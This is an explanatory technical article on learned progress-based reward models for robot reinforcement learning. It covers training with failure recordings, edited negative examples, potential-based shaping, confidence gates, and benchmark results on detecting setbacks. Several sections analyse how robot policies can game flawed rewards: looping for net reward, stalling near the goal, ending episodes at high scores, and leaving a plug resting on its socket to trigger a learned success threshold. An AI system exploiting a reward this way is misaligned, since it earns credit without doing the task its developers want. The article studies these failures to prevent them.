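Liang and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model ranks failed, suboptimal and successful attempts. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The table shows results for recordings from scenes outside the training data. About half of the robot types in these recordings were also new to the model.

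| Training | Kendall's τ | Value-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| + comparisons, without failed recordings | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| + failed recordings | 0.64 | 0.94 |

If there are no ties, these τ values mean that the model ranked about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The larger gain came from comparisons made from reversed videos and mismatched instructions, before the training data included any failed recordings. In a simulated test on unseen tasks, failed recordings helped more, raising τ from 0.74 to 0.92, but adding them also doubled the amount of training data. Value-order correlation on successful videos barely changed in the table, so that metric alone would not have shown the improvement.

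Training on failures from the robot's own domain can help further. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC, a dataset of 11,000 trajectories with failures and corrections, which raised τ on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80. A general vision-language model fine-tuned on the same data reached only 0.10, so the failure data worked much better in a model that had already learned to compare executions.

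### Does the bad behaviour have to be real?

Tian and colleagues argue that good reward models require real recordings of failed, clumsy and even dangerous behaviour. They write that altered demonstrations cannot reproduce the failures that occur when a policy has to act in situations created by its own mistakes. They accept that such data are expensive to collect, because robots work in real time and can break things, and mainly ask laboratories to stop discarding recordings of failures that already occur in everyday work.

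One test of the idea added examples of failure to the prompt of GVL, which needs no training. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Descriptions with video of real failures raised ranking accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where mistakes are easy to see. For pouring and tool use, GVL also needed a score for every moment of the failed video, which raised accuracy by about 10%.

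Nobody had labelled those moments, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of rollouts ten times. They kept a set of scores that ranked the pair the same way the human evaluator had, and used the worse rollout's scores as the example.

This is evidence that examples of failure help one model, GVL, which learns from its prompt. The experiment involved no training, and the examples came from the tasks that GVL then scored, so they may not help with a new task. The experiment also didn't test a prompt with an equal number of successful videos. Nor did it compare real failures with simulated or edited ones, so the claim that the failures must be *real* is supported mostly by argument.

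Vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet, but according to Tian and colleagues, those accidents seldom involve robots and don't come with human judgments of how bad they were. Human evaluators caught these mistakes without force or touch signals, which suggests that the lack of such signals in camera footage doesn't fully explain why the model missed them. Hand-written rules, such as "the lid must never touch the bowl", could also replace part of a learned reward, but writing them for every open-ended task is difficult.

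Tian and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues less than they seem to. Tian's group regards synthetic failures as a complement to real ones, and proposes a cycle in which failures on real robots improve the simulator, which then produces more varied failures for training. Lee's group found that real failures from one platform don't prepare a model for other robots, but still included those failures in every training mixture.

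### Editing a failure into a successful recording

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* turns successful recordings into negative examples by editing the images. It also makes harmless edits, so a model can learn which changes matter. The table again uses the example of a robot that puts a can in a box.

| Edit | What changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The gripper holds or approaches a cup, and the can is elsewhere | Failure |
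| Empty grasp | The space between the fingers is empty | Failure |
| Non-release | The can stays in the gripper when it should be in the box | Failure |
| Target replacement | Another object takes the can's place in the scene | Failure |
| Partial occlusion | A hand, board or cloth hides part of the work | Harmless |
| Background change | A small detail away from the work looks different | Harmless |
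| Distractors | Irrelevant objects appear or disappear | Harmless |
| Colour change | An object other than the can has a new colour | Harmless |

The software first identifies the task's actions and target object from the instruction. For grasping, it can use three of the failure edits (wrong object, empty grasp and target replacement). For placing, it can use wrong object, target replacement and non-release. If the task has several legitimate objects, the software avoids swapping one for another when a different failure edit is possible. Opening, closing, switching and pushing get only harmless edits, so the model is never trained on, for example, an edited failure to open a drawer.

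Next, the software picks the phase to edit. An empty grasp makes no sense while the arm is far from the can, so edits to a grasp can begin only after 18% of the recording, and edits to a placement after 28%. Non-release edits begin only when the robot should let go. In a simple task, these edits continue to the end of the recording. Changes to the background, distractors or colours start with the first frame, because an object that appeared at the moment of the grasp would itself be a clue.

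The percentages are the same for every recording, so they depend on elapsed time much as progress labels do. In a pick-and-place task, the software sets the start of placing at 45%, but an operator who hesitated may still be reaching for the can. The editing prompt has separate instructions for an empty gripper and a full one, which should prevent some of the resulting errors.

An image-editing model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, then edits one frame from one camera at a time. It also receives up to 13 other frames from the same camera, in time order, which show what the can looks like and where it started. The prompt forbids any change to the robot's pose, including the position and opening of the gripper. The arm therefore looks the same in the original, the harmless edit and the failure, so the reward model has to detect failure from the objects rather than from the arm's position.

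The fixed pose also makes some failures unrealistic. When a real gripper misses a can, its fingers usually close much further than they would around the can, but in the edited image they stay as far apart as the can was wide. Real mistakes also lead the arm away from the demonstrated path. In an edited failure, the arm follows that path exactly, so it moves to the box with an empty gripper and never searches for the can.

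The successful recordings come from the simulators RoboCasa and LIBERO and from real robots in the AgiBot World dataset. The supplement, but not the main text, also lists RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator in which the researchers later trained policies. If the supplement is right, the reward model's training data already included scenes from that simulator.

### A progress scale that goes below zero

Each edited frame has the same position in the recording as its original, so its label depends on the original's time-based progress g:

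Φ = g  for the original and for a harmless edit

Φ = −g  for a failure edit

A frame labeled 0.6 therefore keeps that label if a board hides part of the scene, but is relabeled −0.6 if the can disappears from the gripper.

The hop needs a new lower limit to cover negative values. On the original scale, a fall in progress was a fraction of the distance down to 0. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* replaces this 0 with L, which is 0 if both observations are valid and −1 if either is a failure:

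H(p, q) = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / (1 − Φ_p)  if progress rises

H(p, q) = (Φ_q − Φ_p) / (Φ_p − L)  if progress falls

If the robot goes from a valid state at 0.4 to a failed one at −0.6, it loses 1.0 of the 1.4 between 0.4 and −1, so the hop is −0.71. If it then recovers to 0.4, it gains 1.0 of the 1.6 between −0.6 and 1, and the hop is +0.625.

| Progress before → after | What happens | Hop |
|---|---|---|
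| 0.4 → 0.6 | The robot carries the can towards the box | +0.33 |
| 0.4 → 0.4 | A distractor appears | 0 |
| 0.4 → −0.6 | The robot continues without the can | −0.71 |
| −0.6 → −0.8 | It carries the empty gripper further | −0.50 |
| −0.6 → −0.3 | It goes back towards the can | +0.19 |
| −0.6 → 0.4 | It has the can again | +0.625 |

The scale usefully lowers the score when the robot carries on towards the box after an empty grasp, and raises it when the robot goes back for another try. However, no recording shows this recovery. The software creates recovery pairs by putting an edited frame before an unedited one, so the can simply reappears in the gripper. ReSTEP, by contrast, shows robots that actually drop a bottle and pick it up again.

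During a rollout, no one tells the system whether the robot has failed, so it has to infer L. It compares the current observation with the start. Since the start has a progress of 0, a negative hop means failure, and L becomes −1 for the comparison with the goal as well. This makes the estimate sensitive near the beginning of a task. Suppose the robot has barely moved, the hop from the start is +0.02 and the hop from the goal is −0.98. Both comparisons then give a progress of 0.02. If the hop from the start is −0.02 instead, the comparison with the goal gives

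1 − 0.98 × 2 = −0.96

If the hop since the previous observation is 0, a change of only four percentage points in the model's output lowers the average of the three estimates from about 0.01 to −0.33. The average is less sensitive later in a valid execution, when the hop from the start is usually well above zero.

### What the negative scale leaves unresolved

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* describes −g as a designed coordinate, not a probability of failure or a literal percentage. It makes the same mistake count for more later in the task. Holding the wrong object lowers the score by 0.6 at a progress of 0.3, and by 1.6 at 0.8. This makes some sense for an empty grasp, because a robot that has carried its empty gripper further has a longer way back. But a glass broken at 0.2 would get only −0.2, while a can that the robot just has to let go of at 0.9 gets −0.9.

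The scale also gives no credit for work that is still intact. If the robot has put one of two cans in the box and misses the second at 0.7, it gets −0.7. A robot that never moved gets 0, although it has achieved less.

Editing may leave traces that the model learns to recognise, such as a blurred edge where the can used to be. The harmless edits are a partial safeguard. The same software makes them, so the model can't treat every trace as a sign of failure. But failure edits usually rebuild the area around the gripper or the target, while most harmless edits leave it unchanged. A useful control would be to have the editor remove the can, paint the same can back and label the result harmless. If the model gave these images low scores, it would be reacting to the traces.

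None of the four failure edits shows a collision, a spill or a damaged object, so they wouldn't teach a model to penalise the lid that hit the bowl. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer may also miss rare or subtle failures, even after training on a million recordings. A developer can estimate how well a model handles unfamiliar failures by leaving one kind out of training and testing on it. If a model trained without non-release examples still lowers its score when the gripper fails to release an object, it has generalised beyond the failures in its training data.

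The offline evidence for the edits is modest. Adding edited images and a set of general questions about pictures to the older reward model's training raised its mean value-order correlation without panels from 0.954 to 0.967. Most of that rise probably came from the edits, because adding the questions to the new model's training, which already included edited images, changed the correlation by only 0.002. But the test videos contain edits made by the same procedure, so they can't show how the model handles a real missed grasp.

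### The order of the training examples

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* trains on large hops before small ones, to teach the model to tell success from failure before it learns small steps of progress. Each of the two stages uses 200,000 pairs. The software ranks pairs by hop size within each kind of pair, so that the more common kinds don't dominate, and the first stage draws on the largest 40%.

Repeating some large hops in the second stage raised the mean value-order correlation only from 0.9866 to 0.9872. Random order gave 0.9858. In a 100-frame video, the gain from 0.9858 to 0.9872 would put a typical frame about a quarter of a place closer to its correct position. Each schedule had only one training run, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

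## Turning progress estimates into a reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for each step, and there are several ways to compute one from a progress score. If the score is 0.4 before an action and 0.7 after it, a developer could reward the hop, the difference between the scores or the new score itself. These choices can lead to different behaviour even when every score is correct.

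### Why hops make a poor reward

If the developer uses the hop as the reward, a robot that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 progress and back receives +0.50 and then −0.43. The loop gives it a net reward of 0.07 for no progress, and it can repeat the loop until the episode ends.

For a loop between progress a and a higher progress b, the profit is

(b − a)/(1 − a) − (b − a)/b = (b − a)(a + b − 1) / [b(1 − a)]

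This is positive whenever a + b is greater than 1, so a loop loses reward early in a task but gains it later, with the largest gains near the goal. A robot that pushes a plug from an estimated progress of 0.8 to 0.95 and then pulls it back to 0.8 gains 0.59 each time. Two loops give it more than a reward of 1 for finishing the task, and finishing would end the episode, so the robot could collect no further reward.

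### Why plain differences encourage stalling

A reward equal to the difference in progress, Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, removes this profit if there is no discount, because the gain of 0.3 and the loss of 0.3 cancel out. With a discount factor γ below 1, however, Tan and colleagues show that the return over an endless episode is

Σₜ₌₀ γᵗ(Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) = −Φ₀ + (1 − γ) Σₜ₌₁ γᵗ⁻¹Φₜ

Apart from the constant −Φ₀, the return is the same as if the robot earned (1 − γ)Φ for every time step it spent at progress Φ. Tan and colleagues call this a "semantic trap" because a policy can earn a high return by reaching a high progress score and staying there.

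For example, a robot at an estimated progress of 0.9 can attempt a final insertion that succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the part drops, progress falls to 0.2 and the robot cannot try again. Waiting earns nothing, while the attempt earns +0.1 if it succeeds and −0.7 if it fails, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 0.875. Adding a reward of 1 for success lowers this threshold to about 0.39. With the success reward alone, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

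Tan and colleagues found that the success rate on three real-world tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without the correction described next. The policies nearly finished the tasks and then stalled.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell published the standard correction, *potential-based shaping*, in 1999. It keeps the task reward rₜ and adds the discounted next score minus the present one:

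r′ₜ = rₜ + γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ

The score Φ is called the potential. Over three steps, the added terms sum to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Over T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. Setting the final score to zero leaves only −Φ₀. The robot can't change its starting score, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

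The same calculation works from any later state. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s, then

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same number from every action's return, so the best action doesn't change. In the insertion example, waiting forever now has a return of −0.9 and the attempt has an expected return of p − 0.9, so the attempt is again worthwhile for any p above zero.

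Shaping also prevents the robot from gaining reward by repeating a loop. With γ = 0.98, moving from a progress estimate of 0.4 to 0.7 earns +0.286, and moving back earns −0.308. The loop gains the robot nothing and delays the task reward.

### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires a task reward that doesn't come from the score. A shaping term can speed up learning of a task, but it can't define the task, because without a separate task reward every policy has the same return, −Φ₀.

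The score must also stay fixed during training. Suppose a developer updates the reward model mid-rollout, and the new version scores the same moment 0.6 instead of 0.5. The step into that moment adds γ × 0.5 and the step out of it subtracts 0.6, so the two no longer cancel. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* avoids this by freezing the reward model. A developer who updates the model would have to recompute the shaping rewards of stored rollouts.

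The discount in the shaping term must match the one in the learning algorithm. A plain difference in progress is a shaping term with a discount of 1, which is why it fails when the algorithm uses 0.98. A mismatch can also arise when the system queries a slow reward model only every fifth step. The correct term is then γ⁵Φₜ₊₅ − Φₜ, where γ⁵ is about 0.90 if γ is 0.98.

Finally, the potential must be zero when the episode ends. Otherwise the robot keeps γᵀΦ_T as a bonus. With a discount of 0.98, a robot that ends an episode without success at a score of 0.9 earns an extra 0.12 if the episode lasts 100 steps and 0.60 if it lasts 20. If the robot can end an episode itself, for example by leaving its workspace, it may learn to do so when its score is high.

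Setting the last potential to zero produces odd rewards in the final step. A robot that succeeds from a score of 0.98 receives only 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 in that step, because it has already received most of the reward. A robot whose episode ends in a failed state at −0.6 receives +0.6, which cancels an earlier penalty. An algorithm that uses only the last few steps of a rollout could therefore learn to prefer the failure to the success.

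Episodes that end at a time limit should be handled separately, because the robot could have continued. Some algorithms add a prediction of the return it would still have earned, and with these the last potential should be kept. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* requires zero potential at termination but doesn't specify what happens at time limits. In the first version, Tan and colleagues prove the guarantee by letting T go to infinity, which makes the last term vanish, but the term may not vanish in real episodes because they are finite.

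Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly an algorithm finds it. In the simulation experiments of *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, four reward models used with the same shaping formula gave average success rates ranging from 72.2% to 86.8% after 300 epochs.

### Scores that depend on history

A model that uses rollout history can give the same view different scores. The guarantee still holds if the state includes that history. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, the state consists of the current observation, the panels of earlier frames and the previous progress estimate. Having the block above the pegs in the second round is then a different state from having it there in the fourth.

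The score at step t must depend only on what has happened by then. GVL doesn't meet this condition because it needs the whole video. The robot's next action could change the score at step t, so shaping would no longer subtract the same number for every action.

History can also make learning harder for the *critic*, a network in many algorithms that predicts the return. When the block is above the pegs, the correct shift in the return is −0.125, −0.375, −0.625 or −0.875, depending on the round. A critic that receives only the current images can't distinguish these cases and will tend to predict the average. Giving it the current potential as an extra input would solve this part of the problem.

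Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, use history for another purpose. Their system learns a short scoring program from five demonstrations and applies it to the tracked positions of objects. They point out that a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment has almost the same shaped return as one that never tried, because only the first and last potentials matter. To preserve credit for the lift, they add a second potential Ψ, which depends on the highest milestone m reached so far:

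r′ₜ = rₜ + [γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ] + [γΨ(mₜ₊₁) − Ψ(mₜ)]

Suppose there are ten milestones worth 0.1 each. If a robot reaches 0.9 and then drops the object, Φ loses most of its value, but Ψ stays at 0.9.

Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy remains the same, since Ψ is also a potential once the state includes m. But if the final potential is zero, Ψ also cancels out over the whole episode, and dropping the object again earns the same return as making no attempt. If Ψ is kept at the end, the return does reward partial success, but the proof no longer covers finite episodes. Milestones can still help an algorithm that learns from individual steps, because a drop no longer cancels all of the earlier reward at once.

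On a real robot, this method unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 trials after an hour of training. Policies trained with a sparse reward or with ReWiND failed in all 20. The three methods used different scores as well as different rewards, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the milestones.

### What remains without a discount

For its simulation experiments, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares rollouts with each other and needs no critic. It collects groups of eight rollouts and uses a discount of 1. If the algorithm compares total returns, each rollout gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces its actions:

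Aᵢ = (Gᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here Gᵢ is the total return of rollout i. Without a discount, the shaping terms sum to Φ_T − Φ₀. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Φ₀ is always zero, so the dense reward reduces to the final score, Φ_T, no matter how many times the system queries the reward model. If Φ_T is also zero, the shaping terms add nothing to the return.

The final score can still be useful when all eight rollouts fail. A sparse reward gives them equal returns, so the policy has nothing to learn from. If the final scores are instead 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1 for each of the other six, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +2, −2 and six zeros. But scores of 0.105, 0.095 and 0.1 for each of the other six give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore make a tiny error in the reward model as influential as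 a large difference in progress.

The task reward also has to be large enough to outweigh errors in the final score. With a success reward of 1, a successful rollout with a mistaken final score of −0.6 would have a return of 0.4, less than a failed rollout that ends at 0.9. The sparse baseline in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* gives 5 for success. If the shaped conditions use the same value, a failure can't have a higher return than a success, because the final score always lies between −1 and 1.

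GRPO can also give each step its own advantage, based on the rewards that follow it. The shaping rewards from step t onward sum to Φ_T − Φₜ, so intermediate scores would influence learning. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* used the RLinf training framework for these experiments but doesn't specify which GRPO variant it used. If the algorithm had compared total returns and set the final potential to zero, the paper's four reward models would have provided identical training signals. The differences in success rate suggest that the signals were not identical, although chance could explain some of these differences because each condition had one training run.

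The policy outputs 25 actions at a time, so a rollout of 200 steps contains eight decisions. Giving them all the same advantage loses less information than it would with 200 separate decisions.

### Earning reward in a failed state

The real-robot experiments in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* use a discount of 0.98 and a progress scale that goes below zero. A robot that remains in a failed state at −0.6 earns

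0.98 × (−0.6) − (−0.6) = +0.012

at every step, while a robot that pauses at 0.9 loses 0.018 per step. This looks as though the reward favours failure, but the full return shows that it doesn't. If the robot fell from 0.4 to −0.6, that step earned −0.988. Remaining at −0.6 forever then adds 0.588 in discounted reward, for a total of −0.4. A robot that stays at 0.4 forever also has a shaping return of −0.4.

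The failure therefore brings no lasting penalty, though the robot misses the task reward. The large immediate penalty can still discourage the mistake early in training, when the critic can't yet predict the task reward. Moving from the failed state back to −0.3 earns +0.306, far more than staying in the failed state.

A developer who doesn't want to give positive rewards for doing nothing can add 1 to every potential except the final one, which stays at zero. The failed state then has a potential of 0.4, and remaining in it earns −0.008 per step. This changes when the rewards arrive but not how the policies rank.

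### Combining three progress estimates

Φ is an estimate, and its errors pass into the reward. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* takes the plain average of three comparisons, called hops, with the start, the goal and the previous observation. If the hop from the start is negative, the system reads all three hops on a failure scale that goes down to −1, instead of the valid scale that ends at 0. A mistake in this sign therefore also affects the other two estimates.

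Suppose the last estimate was 0.45, which was correct, and the model makes an error only in the comparison with the start.

| Estimate | No error | Valid state, hop from start misread as −0.1 | Failed state, hop from start misread as +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| From the start | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| From the goal | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| From the previous observation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
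| Average | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In the valid state, the hop from the goal is −0.5, which is correct. This gives a progress of 0.5 on the valid scale, but 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 after the switch to the failure scale. The average is therefore (−0.1 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.13.

The opposite error, in which the model fails to detect the failure, is worse because the system then converts both of the other hops on the valid scale and gives a failed state at −0.5 a positive score. In this example, that score is slightly higher than the valid state's.

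One wrong reading also affects later estimates, because the next comparison starts from the last average. If the robot stays at 0.5 and all further readings are correct, the estimate recovers from 0.13 to 0.38 and then 0.46, with the error shrinking by two thirds each time. With γ = 0.98, the reward is −0.32 at the misreading and +0.24 at the next step, instead of the correct +0.04 and −0.01. With shaping, such errors cancel over a complete episode, but the algorithm may still penalise a good action and reinforce whatever the robot did next.

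A developer could switch to the failure scale only after several negative readings in a row. This would filter out isolated errors but delay the response to real failures.

### Withholding reward when the model is unsure

Some methods limit the damage by ignoring estimates that seem unreliable. Robo-Dopamine's optional consistency check reduces an update when the estimates from the start and the goal disagree. The check divides the disagreement by the mean estimate, so it is much stricter early in a task. At the sensitivity used in the simulation experiments, estimates of 0.49 and 0.51 give an update a weight of 0.97, but estimates of 0.04 and 0.06 give it a weight of only 0.04. Tan and colleagues chose this strictness because they consider precise guidance critical at the beginning, but it could also hide a robot's small early progress.

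RARM, Yang and colleagues' system for following a single demonstration, has a stricter gate that withholds all reward when the match with the demonstration is too weak. They designed the gate to reduce false rewards during training, and their ablations suggest that it is important. It needs no separate uncertainty model because it reuses the similarity score that finds the matching clip.

RARM rewards the robot only when its estimated progress reaches a new maximum. The robot therefore gains no extra reward by going back and forth, but it also keeps the reward for putting a can in the box if it then knocks the can out. The milestones of Xu and colleagues are similar, but they enter the reward as a difference in potential, whereas RARM's reward is not a shaping term.

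When shaping rewards changes in estimated progress, a gate for low-confidence estimates should hold the last confident score rather than set the reward to zero. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 with high confidence, confidence drops while the robot moves back, and it recovers when the estimate is 0.4 again. Ignoring the discount, setting the reward to zero during the return gives the robot +0.3 per loop. Holding the score at 0.7 until confidence recovers gives a reward of −0.3 at that point, so the total reward for the loop is zero.

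Another way to measure uncertainty is to have the model output a probability distribution. *WARP-RM* (2026) predicts the change in progress since the start of a short window as probabilities over evenly spaced bins. Its training target splits the probability between the two nearest bin centres. For example, if those centres are 0.3 and 0.4, a change of 0.34 becomes 60% at 0.3 and 40% at 0.4.

*WARP-RM* curates training data for imitation rather than withholding reward, but a similar output could control a gate that holds the last score whenever the distribution is too wide. For example, if a model of absolute progress predicts equal peaks at 0.125 and 0.875, the average of 0.5 hides the uncertainty, but the standard deviation of 0.375 shows it clearly.

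None of these gates detects a wrong estimate that has high confidence. A model trained on successful demonstrations may estimate progress with the same confidence whether the gripper has grasped a can or closed behind it. A strict gate also withholds reward from good behaviour that looks unfamiliar, which slows learning when the robot finds a new way to do the task.

### When the learned score is the only reward

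In the first version of Robo-Dopamine, the reward model also supplies the task reward. The system gives a reward of 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so the robot can train without a person watching for success. Shaping then preserves the policy that is best at reaching an estimate of 0.95, which may not be the best policy for the task.

Suppose the model gives 0.96 to a plug that rests on its socket without being inserted, and the episode ends once the robot receives the reward. If the robot can rest the plug there after 40 steps, the reward's discounted value at the start of the episode is 0.98⁴⁰, or 0.45. Inserting the plug after 50 steps gives a value of 0.36. The best policy under this reward therefore leaves the plug resting on the socket, and the shaping terms help the algorithm find that policy sooner.

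Errors in the task reward don't cancel the way errors in the potential do, so any drift that remains after the averaging is more serious here. It could push the progress estimate past the threshold while the robot stands still.

An independent success signal can come from a person, a sensor or a separately trained classifier. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* adds shaping to the simulator's success reward and, on the real robot, to a reward for each completed insertion. These setups come closer to meeting the guarantee's conditions.

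A classifier can make mistakes too, and a policy may learn to exploit them. Liang and colleagues note that a model used to choose among candidates only has to rank them correctly, whereas in shaping, a policy optimises against the model's score. If the score is also the task reward, it defines success, and the policy optimises against that definition as well.

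## Testing the reward model before a policy trains on it

Recorded rollouts can expose many of a reward model's errors before a robot learns from them. A developer can test a model in five steps:

1. Collect rollouts of learned policies, including failures, and mark every moment when the task loses ground.
2. Count how many of these losses the model detects and how many false alarms it raises.
3. Repeat the count for each kind of mistake.
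4. Repeat it with camera views that hide the outcome.
5. Check whether the final scores rank whole rollouts correctly.

Much of the evidence on how current models perform comes from the RRM-Bench-1K benchmark. Liang and colleagues (the survey team, not the Robometer group) built it and used it to test 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

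### Labelling what happened

RRM-Bench-1K contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standard tasks, so the failures are the policies' own mistakes. Many videos repeat an execution from another camera or pair it with a narrower instruction. The counts that Liang and colleagues report imply fewer than 220 separate executions.

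Annotators divided each instruction into units, such as one object in its correct place, and marked the moments when the robot attempted, completed or lost a unit. A program turned these marks into a progress score. In one execution, a robot is supposed to put books back on a shelf but sweeps the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds. The labelled progress falls to zero because the robot has lost everything it had achieved.

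The program also gives provisional credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. This causes about half of the falls in the benchmark. If a model gives no credit until a grasp succeeds, its score stays flat during a failed attempt, which counts as both a missed rise and a missed fall. Some of the errors below therefore reflect a difference in when the model and the program give credit.

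### Counting falls in progress

The benchmark compares observations one second apart and keeps only the transitions in which labelled progress changes. There are 17,381 of these, and progress falls in 1,702, or 9.8%. Three numbers describe how well a model detects the falls:

precision = correctly predicted falls / all predicted falls

recall = correctly predicted falls / all real falls

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

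Suppose progress falls in 10 of 100 transitions and rises in the other 90. A model detects 5 of the falls but labels a quarter of the rises as falls, or 22.5 on average. Its recall is 0.5, its precision is 5/27.5, or 0.18, and its F1 is about 0.27. If each predicted fall led to a penalty, more than four out of five penalties would be for transitions in which the robot made progress.

The false alarm rate in this example is realistic. The median specialised model in the benchmark predicted a fall in 25% of the transitions where the task advanced.

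Two trivial predictors provide baselines for these scores. Always predicting a rise is right 90% of the time but gives a falling F1 of zero. Always predicting a fall gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.098, so its falling F1 is 0.18. A model with a falling F1 of 0.2 is therefore only slightly better on this measure than always predicting a fall.

### How well current models detect falls

The table shows results with one camera. It separates the results for GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, into queries with two observations and queries with the whole sequence.

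| Evaluator | VOC | Precision for falls | Recall for falls | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC-Cut (30B) | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder (27B) | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| Robometer (4B) | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs | – | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequences | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
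| Always predicts a fall | – | 0.098 | 1.000 | 0.178 |

VLAC-Cut, whose training data include failures and recoveries, has the highest falling F1 of the specialised models, but it still misses nearly three quarters of the falls. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was not trained specifically as a reward model for robots, does better but also misses most of them.

A model can have a high value-order correlation (VOC) and still detect falls poorly. RoboReward's VOC of 0.807 is among the highest for specialised models, but its falling F1 is the lowest. It gives only five grades, so its output stays the same in 73% of the transitions. Its VOC can still be high because a score that rises in a few large steps can correlate well with time.

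The test has two limits that matter for a dense reward. It checks only the direction of a change, so a drop of 0.01 counts as much as a drop of 0.9. A model whose score fluctuates slightly could have a low F1 but cause little harm as a reward. A developer can check for this by counting only predicted falls above a chosen size, such as 0.05. The main test also leaves out moments when labelled progress stays level, so false alarms during a pause don't affect F1. The developer needs to count these separately, because a robot in training often spends time making no progress.

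### Four contrasts

An average over all falls mostly reflects common mistakes. Of the 1,702 falls, 863 end a failed attempt and 704 follow a drop or a failure to release an object. Only 54 follow a misplaced object, and 66 follow the loss of something the robot had already achieved. Liang and colleagues therefore built four groups of videos around cases that a random sample would rarely contain or would leave unlabelled.

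| Contrast | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes a table, but the stain remains | A lower score than for a wipe that removes the stain |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | A lower score than for the right basket |
| Achievement later lost | A shelved book falls when the robot knocks over the shelf | A drop in the score when the book falls |
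| Hidden decisive view | The camera faces a closed drawer front and can't see inside | No judgment, or a less certain one |

The first two groups also provide a test for false credit, which counts how many of 34 failed executions get a final score at least as high as the median score of successful executions of the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 72% for the 8-billion-parameter version of VLAC. It was 50% for VLAC-Cut, even though that was the best specialised model at detecting falls. The gap between 3% and 9% amounts to only two videos, but the gap between 9% and 50% is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

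Wrong destinations are especially difficult for general-purpose models. In one video, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full progress. To test whether a model responds to a type of mistake, the researchers compare its recall for that type with how often it predicts falls in progress overall. A model that predicted falls at random in 30% of transitions would detect about 30% of mistakes of any type by chance.

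Every general-purpose model exceeded its overall rate by at least 10 percentage points on drops and release failures, but none did so by more than 4 points on wrong placements. A dropped object looks like a setback in any task, whereas a neat placement is wrong only if it doesn't match the instruction. Robometer exceeded its overall rate by 19 points on wrong placements, perhaps because its training included mismatched instructions, but it still missed at least half of the wrong placements.

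A related test uses executions in which the robot has completed one part of a longer task. The score should be higher when the instruction names only that part than when it names the whole task. General-purpose models that received the full sequence scored the instruction for the completed part higher in 68% to 90% of comparisons, but the four Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29% to 38%. Such low rates are a concern for developers who split a long task into short instructions and use the score to decide when to move to the next one.

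Models respond more clearly to lost achievements. Robometer detected 55% of these falls, 40 percentage points above its overall rate, while VLAC-Cut detected 15%. When the robot knocked over the bookshelf, the scores from five of the nine plotted models dropped to 0.05 or below. The scores from VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it estimates progress, ended higher than before the accident. All 66 of these falls come from seven executions, so a few more accidents could change the percentages considerably.

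### Pairs or whole sequences

The same model can give very different results depending on how a developer queries it. In a *pair* query, the model receives two observations one second apart and must answer +1 or −1. In a *sequence* query, it receives one image per second from the whole video, typically 15 in total, and gives each a completion score from 0 to 100.

Pair queries detect more falls but raise more false alarms. The next table converts the precision and recall of three models into counts per 1,000 transitions, of which about 98 are falls.

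| Model | Pairs: falls detected | Pairs: false alarms | Sequences: falls detected | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35 | 72 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 90 | 23 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38 | 93 | 19 | 9 |

GPT-6.1 Sol detects about a third fewer falls with sequence queries than with the other query style, but it raises only an eighth as many false alarms. F1 doesn't show this trade-off, because the scores for the two styles are similar, at 0.340 and 0.366.

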